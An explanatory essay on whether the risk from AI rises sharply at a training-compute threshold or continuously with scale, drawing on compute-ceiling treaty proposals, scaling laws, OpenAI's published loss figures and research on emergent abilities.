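# Whether AI Risk Has a Sharp Compute Threshold or Rises Continuously with Scale

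## What "the compute at which danger begins" could mean

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It has grown many millions of times over since 2018, and models' abilities have broadly grown with it. For that reason, people who fear that a future model could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems escaping human control, have often proposed limits on training compute. Some limits only trigger duties such as reporting and safety tests. Others are ceilings that no developer may exceed. The wider idea of slowing AI on purpose gained support inside the industry in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with a list of draft regulations.

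The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Its model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans training runs above 10^24 operations. According to the treaty's notes, the drafters chose this figure because it is below the level at which they expect AIs to be dangerous, given current methods. This assumes that such a level exists. In a longer explanation, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI acknowledges the uncertainty: "How high is too high? Unfortunately, nobody knows." *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals with strict ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. The proposals' different dates and political ambitions probably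 account for some of this range, but some may come from vagueness about what the ceiling is supposed to mark.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one NVIDIA A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25.

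Developers do this arithmetic in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for successful answers or actions. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total at the time. Treaty drafters tend to count everything. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, part of another draft treaty, defines FLOP to include both training and post-training. The wider count makes more sense for a ceiling, since a developer could otherwise move work into whichever stage the limit didn't cover.

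Two measures of the result are common. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score for overall ability. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research institute Epoch AI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

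### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Computation is harmless in itself, and MIRI would rather directly limit what models can do. But testers can measure a model's abilities only after training, which may be too late if the model is sufficiently dangerous. Training compute can be calculated beforehand from the plans for the run. Heim and Koessler list other practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing a developer's secrets. It tracks cost, so the burden of regulation falls on rich companies. A compute limit is also hard to evade, because with a given training method, using less compute generally produces a less capable model.

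All of this matters only if compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that it is, because more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater abilities, and greater abilities with more risk. Compute correlates closely with loss, and researchers have fitted the relation with formulas known as scaling laws. The relation between loss and abilities is looser. Models have got worse at a few tasks as they grew, and on others they have improved suddenly, or appeared to because the test was coarse. The link between abilities and harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Because every link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

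Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach the same view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by comparing the kinds of limit a regulator could set. A limit on risk states how likely and how severe a harm may be. A limit on capability names something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. It is an imperfect substitute for a limit on risk, because harm depends on more than what a model can do. Compute is "even further removed from risk than model capabilities". They conclude that regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer inspection, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

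A compute ceiling does what they advise against, because it bases the final decision on the crudest measure. MIRI in effect replies that the better measures arrive too late to help. Both points seem right, and how much a drafter gives up by relying on compute depends on how catastrophic risk varies with it.

### The risk curve and what a threshold on it might be

Let R(C) be the probability of catastrophe as a function of training compute C, for a fixed date, training methods and safeguards. Fixing the methods matters because better ones let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which shifts the curve left over time. A "danger threshold" could mean any of three things.

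The phrase could mean a true discontinuity, an amount of compute at which R jumps from a lower value to a higher one with no gradual rise in between. This is hard to believe, because a few extra multiplications would have to turn a safe model into a dangerous one. No experiment could confirm it either, because developers only compare models separated by some gap in compute.

It could be a narrow rise, where R is continuous but most of its increase happens within a small span of compute.

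The compute at which danger begins could also be a line that people choose on a gradual slope. Other industries have many such lines. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK's nuclear regulator, which treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Officials set the upper limit according to how much risk they were prepared to accept, not because anything changes in a reactor at one in 10,000.

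Research could in principle discover a narrow rise or a discontinuity, or at least narrow down where the discontinuity lies. It could never discover a chosen line, because that depends on how people weigh danger against benefit. It can only estimate how much risk a given line allows. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accordingly advise regulators to set thresholds by deliberation among many parties and to leave margins of safety. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range and no clear line.

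Writers on compute limits move between these meanings, sometimes without noticing. When Heim and Koessler list the questions policymakers must answer, one is at what values models "start to pose these risks", which sounds like a fact to be discovered. But when they discuss where to set a threshold, they describe a choice that involves a trade-off, since a low threshold burdens developers of harmless models and a high one misses dangerous models.

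MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff. The driver knows the cliff is there but has almost no idea how far off it is, and should therefore brake hard. This uncertainty complicates R itself. Suppose there is a sharp threshold, and a drafter thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP on a log scale. For this drafter, the chance that a ceiling sits above the threshold is 25% at 10^26, 50% at 10^27 and 75% at 10^28. The drafter's estimate of the risk rises gradually even though the threshold is sharp, because it averages over all the places where the threshold might be. So if a forecaster's estimates rise smoothly with compute, that may only reflect uncertainty about where the threshold is, and does not show that the danger itself rises smoothly.

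### How narrow is narrow

The logistic curve, an S-shape that starts flat, steepens and flattens again, gives a convenient way to put a number on sharpness. Measure compute in orders of magnitude, x = log10 C, and write

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

where m is the midpoint of the rise and k its steepness. Here p is the fraction of the full increase that has happened by x. If risk climbs from a floor R0 to a plateau R1, then R = R0 + (R1 − R0) p(x). Height and sharpness are therefore separate matters: a climb from 1% to 2% can be very abrupt, and a climb from 1% to 60% very slow.

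The width of the rise is the distance from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9. The curve reaches 0.1 where exp(−k(x − m)) equals 9, which is at x = m − (ln 9)/k, and by symmetry it reaches 0.9 at x = m + (ln 9)/k. The width is therefore 2 (ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k orders of magnitude. The real risk curve may not be logistic. It could be lopsided or climb in several stages, but the 10%-to-90% width would still be a usable measure.

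Whether a given width counts as narrow depends on how much developers increase compute from one training run to the next. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of about four per year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates a factor of five per year for frontier language models since 2020. The table uses both factors and assumes that each run uses four times the compute of the one before.

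| Steepness k | Width (orders of magnitude) | Compute multiplies by | Runs needed, at 4× per run | Years needed, at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 25,000 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.4 | 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The rise in the bottom row is smooth, but it is only half an order of magnitude wide, so a single fourfold increase in compute can cover most of it. If a developer's last model was at 1% of the full increase, the next would be at 67%, and a start at 10% would lead to 96%. On the top row's curve, the same step from 10% leads only to 17%. A continuous curve can therefore have the same effect as a sharp threshold for everyone affected, because no one trained the models in between. Developers could train those models, at some expense, and would then see the gradual rise.

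The steps between models may be larger than fourfold. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures for OpenAI's GPT models, from 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. If that growth were spread evenly over the five whole-number generations, compute would rise by a factor of about 35 each time, or one and a half orders of magnitude. With steps that large, a rise in danger spread over a much wider range of compute could still fall between two successive models. OpenAI also released versions in between, so the intervals that matter for warning were shorter than the version numbers suggest.

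Benchmarks show how much widths can differ in practice. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, an equally difficult set of visual puzzles. A model must gain about 35 ECI points for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 for the same rise on ARC-AGI. The best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

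These widths are in index points, not FLOP, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ability has no natural unit. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, and a different assumption would stretch some gaps and shrink others. Whether ability "jumped" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. A probability does not have this problem, which is one reason to ask about sharpness in terms of R. The horizontal axis still involves a choice, but counting compute in orders of magnitude makes sense because the industry plans its growth in multiples.

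### Sharp, fast and surprising

People who call the arrival of dangerous AI "sudden" may mean that risk rises sharply over a small increase in compute, that it rises sharply over a short period of time, or that nobody saw it coming. Any one of these can be true without the others.

How sharply risk rises with compute depends only on R(C), but how sharply it rises over time also depends on how quickly developers increase training compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for the growth of frontier training compute. At that pace, developers would take about 15 to 20 months to cross a rise in risk that spans one order of magnitude of compute. A developer who increased compute a hundredfold in one step would cross a rise spanning two orders of magnitude in the time it takes to finish a training run. If a treaty froze training compute, nobody would cross the rise by adding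 compute, however steep it was.

Danger can also rise quickly without an increase in compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models have for the most part used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is well below Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 5 × 10^26 for the 2025 model Grok 4, so some of the recent progress must have come from better methods. The timing of releases can also distort how fast progress appears to be. The y-axis essay imagines a company with an unreleased model far better than its rivals'. If the company releases the model all at once, a chart of model rankings moves up by one place, but if it releases a hundred small upgrades first, the same chart shows an unprecedented burst of progress.

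Predictability depends on whether forecasters know m and k beforehand. Even a gradual rise can surprise everyone if nobody is measuring the right thing. Companies forecast a large model's loss from small trial runs, but as MIRI points out, loss is meaningless on its own until someone ties it to real abilities. A company could predict the loss exactly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

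A sharp rise in risk can be predictable, as the boiling of water is. The closest equivalent in AI is a task that a model must get entirely right to score at all. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how this kind of scoring makes steady gains in the reliability of each step look like a threshold. Someone who tracked the steps could see the threshold approaching. Heim and Koessler accept that continuous measures could forecast jumps in this way, but they caution that finding the right measure is itself hard. The worst case for someone drafting a compute ceiling is a narrow rise that nobody can locate in advance, because every run below it looks safe and each safe run becomes an argument for allowing a larger one.

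## How prediction error and overall ability change with training compute

Researchers find scaling laws by training a series of models by the same method with more and more compute. Pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, which a short formula describes:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

In the formula L = E + aC^(−b), L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is too unpredictable for even a perfect predictor to always guess the next word. The term aC^(−b) is the avoidable part of the loss, where a sets its size and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

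The avoidable part falls slowly as compute grows. In an invented but plausible example, E is 1.70, b is 0.15, and a is chosen so that the avoidable part is 0.30 at 10^24 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable part | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.300 | 2.000 | |
| 10^25 | 0.212 | 1.912 | 4.4% |
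| 10^26 | 0.150 | 1.850 | 3.2% |
| 10^27 | 0.106 | 1.806 | 2.4% |
| 10^28 | 0.075 | 1.775 | 1.7% |

Ten thousand times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and no row stands out from the others. The scaling law has no equivalent of a logistic curve's midpoint, where the curve climbs fastest. Every tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, whether it starts from 10^20 FLOP or from 10^27. Shrinking the avoidable loss from 90% to 10% of its value at any starting point takes (log10 9)/b orders of magnitude more compute, which is 6.4 here. If there is a danger threshold, it must therefore come from a later step between compute and risk.

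The formula is fitted to past training runs, and nobody can prove that the next run will follow it, but developers do rely on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts would fail if loss often jumped between one scale and the next.

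### The losses OpenAI published

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so for models going back to 2022. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly relies on the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Pachocki wants developers to base shared limits partly on this measure.

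His figures are for log-perplexity, another name for the same loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists all the values and the abilities that OpenAI marked on its chart.

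| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Ability marked on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
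| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | |

As prediction error fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%. That increase seems modest next to the gains in ability in the right-hand column. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, using about 10,000 AI agents.

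Pachocki's post links levels of loss to abilities more explicitly. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, Pachocki writes that GPT-4's level coincided with productive chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. He says that below 0.8, OpenAI saw the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". 日本時事新聞 reports that major results began to come one after another once OpenAI ran its internal test of unsolved mathematical problems with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects still more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. The internal model's loss needs to fall by only another 0.032 to reach 0.70, less than the drop between GPT-5.6 Sol in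 July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI set these apparent thresholds after it had seen the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The thresholds are also imprecise. The chart places a cybersecurity expert at 0.828, while the post puts transformative ability in cybersecurity below 0.8. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast with no named ability, so it will be hard to tell afterwards whether it was wrong.

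### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI released them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 released models, leaving out the internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. METR now puts this ratio at four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

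Loss fell unevenly during the slow period before the break. It fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, reached a loss of 0.876, and OpenAI did not beat that figure until a year later.

This pattern fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together the results of two years of research. gw suggests that by then OpenAI also had more computing power than it had been able to use well, so it could do several larger runs within months. gw considers this the leading explanation and faults METR for leaving it out. The loss figures give it some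 support. If loss had kept falling as fast as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it would have been about 0.65 by November 2026, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the scaling law predicts some slowing, but the 2026 models are not ahead of OpenAI's early pace.

Better methods probably also contributed. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports large gains from better methods in small models trained with the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, developers needed about 1/44 as much compute in 2025 as in 2019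 for the same result. The experiment used roughly one ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run, and the gains may be different at frontier scale.

A third possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. This would matter most for risk, because faster research could produce AI that speeds up research further. So far, the timing suggests it was not the main cause. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI report of 18 November in which pretraining staff credited people with every idea they considered important for GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had supplied key insights, but only for GPT-6.2 Astra. More than four-fifths of the fall since GPT-5.2 had happened by GPT-6 Astra. AI could have helped earlier in less visible ways, by writing code and running experiments, and Pachocki credits a minor part of the acceleration to automation.

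The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the shape but raises another concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so loss per token can rise even when the model has not got worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its progress in 2023 and 2024 was better than the chart suggests. The switch cannot explain the fall during 2026, but the choice of test text might. A developer who puts more code into the training data will predict code better without necessarily improving anything else.

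Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps to choose between these explanations. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A flaw in OpenAI's small dataset would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster, and a general speed-up from AI-assisted research would not explain why OpenAI's change is so much sharper. Most likely, there was a modest speed-up across the industry and OpenAI was also recovering from a stall.

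### The capability indices broke earlier

Capability indices did not also turn sharply upward in early 2026, as they should have if loss were a complete measure of ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person, began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

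OpenAI's loss barely moved during that period, because pretraining loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, but Epoch AI scores them at 128 and 142, a gap equal to a year of recent progress at the frontier. Epoch's index rose by 26 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while loss fell by 0.025. Conversely, GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than GPT-4.1, but both score about 137.

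In a 5 December note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose a mechanism in which a model's results depend on how well the underlying model predicts and how effectively it uses additional output tokens to improve its answers, according to Techkoll. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The relative contributions of these two factors have changed over time in OpenAI's models. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index holds the number of output tokens fixed, so better use of tokens can raise scores while loss stays flat. In 2026, improvements in loss may have accounted for a larger share of progress, with the overall pace staying about the same.

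If the hypothesis is right, scores on tests that leave a model little room to think should follow loss more closely and show a break in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some indirect support. It looked for the 2024 speed-up in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, where one straight line fitted the whole period best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

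Even the 2024 acceleration may have been limited to one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist splits the ECI record by developer and finds that OpenAI's scores began rising faster that year, while Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist thinks it may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

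*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on the models available at the time, so the ECI and the time horizon could be distorted in the same way. If so, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Ability plotted against compute

All of these breaks are changes in the trend over time. The effect of compute on ability is easier to see in models that differ in little else, and the ECI record contains a few such families. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on roughly the same amount of text, so their training compute is about proportional to their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. They score 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 128 with 405 billion. The first step adds about ten points per order of magnitude of compute, and the second adds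 between three and four. The scores show no sudden jump, and the gains shrink as the scaling law would suggest. But the uncertainty ranges are wide (94 to 121 for the smallest model), and with only three models, a narrow rise between them could easily go unseen.

If the Llama rates held at the frontier, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude) would add between two and seven index points a year, while the best models have gained 14 a year. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on one family of models, but like the loss data, it suggests that much of the recent gain in ability came from something other than larger pretraining runs.

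Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison with its losses. Raschka would like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, we can learn little from a break about how results change with compute. Suppose a developer follows the invented scaling law above exactly, training at 10^25 FLOP for two years and then moving to 10^27 in the third. Its loss stays at 1.912 and then drops by 0.106 within a year. Plotted by date, the losses show a sharp break, although every model lies on the same smooth curve of loss against compute. A new training method can produce a similar break with no change in compute. The published charts therefore give no evidence of a discontinuity as compute increases, and they can't rule one out.

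For the same reason, Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 cannot be converted into an amount of compute. Suppose OpenAI's exponent b is 0.15 and its methods don't change. If the floor E for its code is 0.50, getting from 0.732 to 0.70 takes about 2.7 times the internal model's training compute. If the floor is 0.65, it takes about 27 times. OpenAI has published neither b nor E, and any improvement in its methods would lower both compute estimates. Even someone certain that danger begins at 0.70 could not set a compute ceiling to within a factor of ten.

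## Whether individual abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but the particular abilities people fear could still arrive abruptly. Researchers have argued about this since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed tasks on which small models do no better than chance and large models clearly do better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By that definition, extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not be enough to predict the ability.

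A few entries from the list:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, writing out the working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, using chain of thought | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
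| Recognising which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The abilities in the table appeared at different amounts of compute, with the bottom row requiring about 28,000 times as much as the top. The amount for a single ability could also differ between model families. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower these figures.

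On the word-sense task in the last row, OpenAI could not get GPT-3 above chance and suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later got above chance with PaLM, without the design change OpenAI had proposed. But PaLM's jump came between a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one trained with about ten times as much. There was no model in between, so performance may have risen steadily over that range.

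Wei later extended the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The total overstates the variety, since 51 of the 137 abilities are separate subjects within the MMLU exam.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford, suggested that the way tests are scored could explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. It looked at the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. Neither rule gives credit for getting closer to the correct answer. One gives a point only if the model's output matches that answer exactly, and the other only if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other.

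Suppose a task needs L correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^L. For a task of 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Accuracy per step rises by a tenth from top to bottom, while the chance of finishing the task rises more than a hundredfold. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly to an evaluator who records only finished tasks.

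Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly in GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped as the models grew when only exact answers counted as correct. When the researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in the same outputs, performance improved steadily. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored slightly above chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image models through the choice of scoring, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

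In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. The paper says only that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not claim that language models can never show real emergent abilities.

Some of its statistics are also open to challenge. Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps using an "emergence score", which divides a model family's total improvement by the typical size of its steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the family's emergence score is 8.5, below the cut-off.

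Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. Both groups therefore accept that models can improve steadily in some way while their scores stay flat. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as a claim that a better choice of score makes the change easier to predict. Even if the change is predictable, a large model can do three-digit sums that a small one nearly always gets wrong.

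### Abilities that wait for a level of loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether any jumps remain when abilities are scored better. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same mix of text, the same tokenizer and the same basic design, and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

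On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school maths problems, models scored at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues also tried two continuous scores on the exams. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same turning point. The Brier score, which measures error in probabilities, improved before the turning point, but only from worse than blind guessing to about the same level. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and no model beat that until its loss fell below about 2.2.

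This is good evidence that some abilities begin at a definite point, even when they are scored continuously. It is weaker evidence that they rise steeply, because scores climbed gradually after that point. In the formula that Du and colleagues propose, ability stays at zero until loss falls to a certain level, then increases as loss falls further. If danger followed the same curve, it would begin at a definite point without warning, but it could take several orders of magnitude more compute to reach its maximum.

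The turning point may also partly reflect the exam format. Later experiments suggest that models' MMLU scores jump when they learn to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form, rather than when they learn the subjects. Du and colleagues partly answer this by noting that scores on a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly from the start, and they attribute the delay to difficulty instead. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer, so it is not comparable with the losses in OpenAI's chart.

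### Sudden learning within a training run

Work in 2025 and 2026 has examined how models change during training, and some of these changes are abrupt. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small open models with many saved training snapshots. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. A model would give the correct next token almost no probability for a long time, and then a high probability one snapshot later. Late snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a jump halfway through would span less than a hundredth of an order of magnitude in compute.

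The jump came at a different time in each run. Larger models jumped earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the snapshot after a jump into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

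Loss could fall smoothly even if models learn individual skills suddenly. Michaud and colleagues theorize that predicting text consists of many separate skills, which networks learn one by one. If there were 10,000 equally important skills, learning one would remove only a ten-thousandth of the avoidable loss. In an artificial task with just 16 outputs to learn, Baherwani and colleagues could see the individual drops in the total loss.

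Some researchers describe such jumps as phase transitions, by analogy with boiling water. The best-known case is grokking, reviewed by Hong and Hong (2025) in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. A small network learning modular arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly gets the new ones right. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel modelled this mathematically for a two-layer network, as an abrupt shift in the balance between a memorising solution and a general one. Hong and Hong also report another transition, in which a model with 3.6 million parameters began to produce whole words from Shakespeare. Because this result comes from one tiny model and a set of word statistics chosen for the purpose, it provides little evidence about frontier models.

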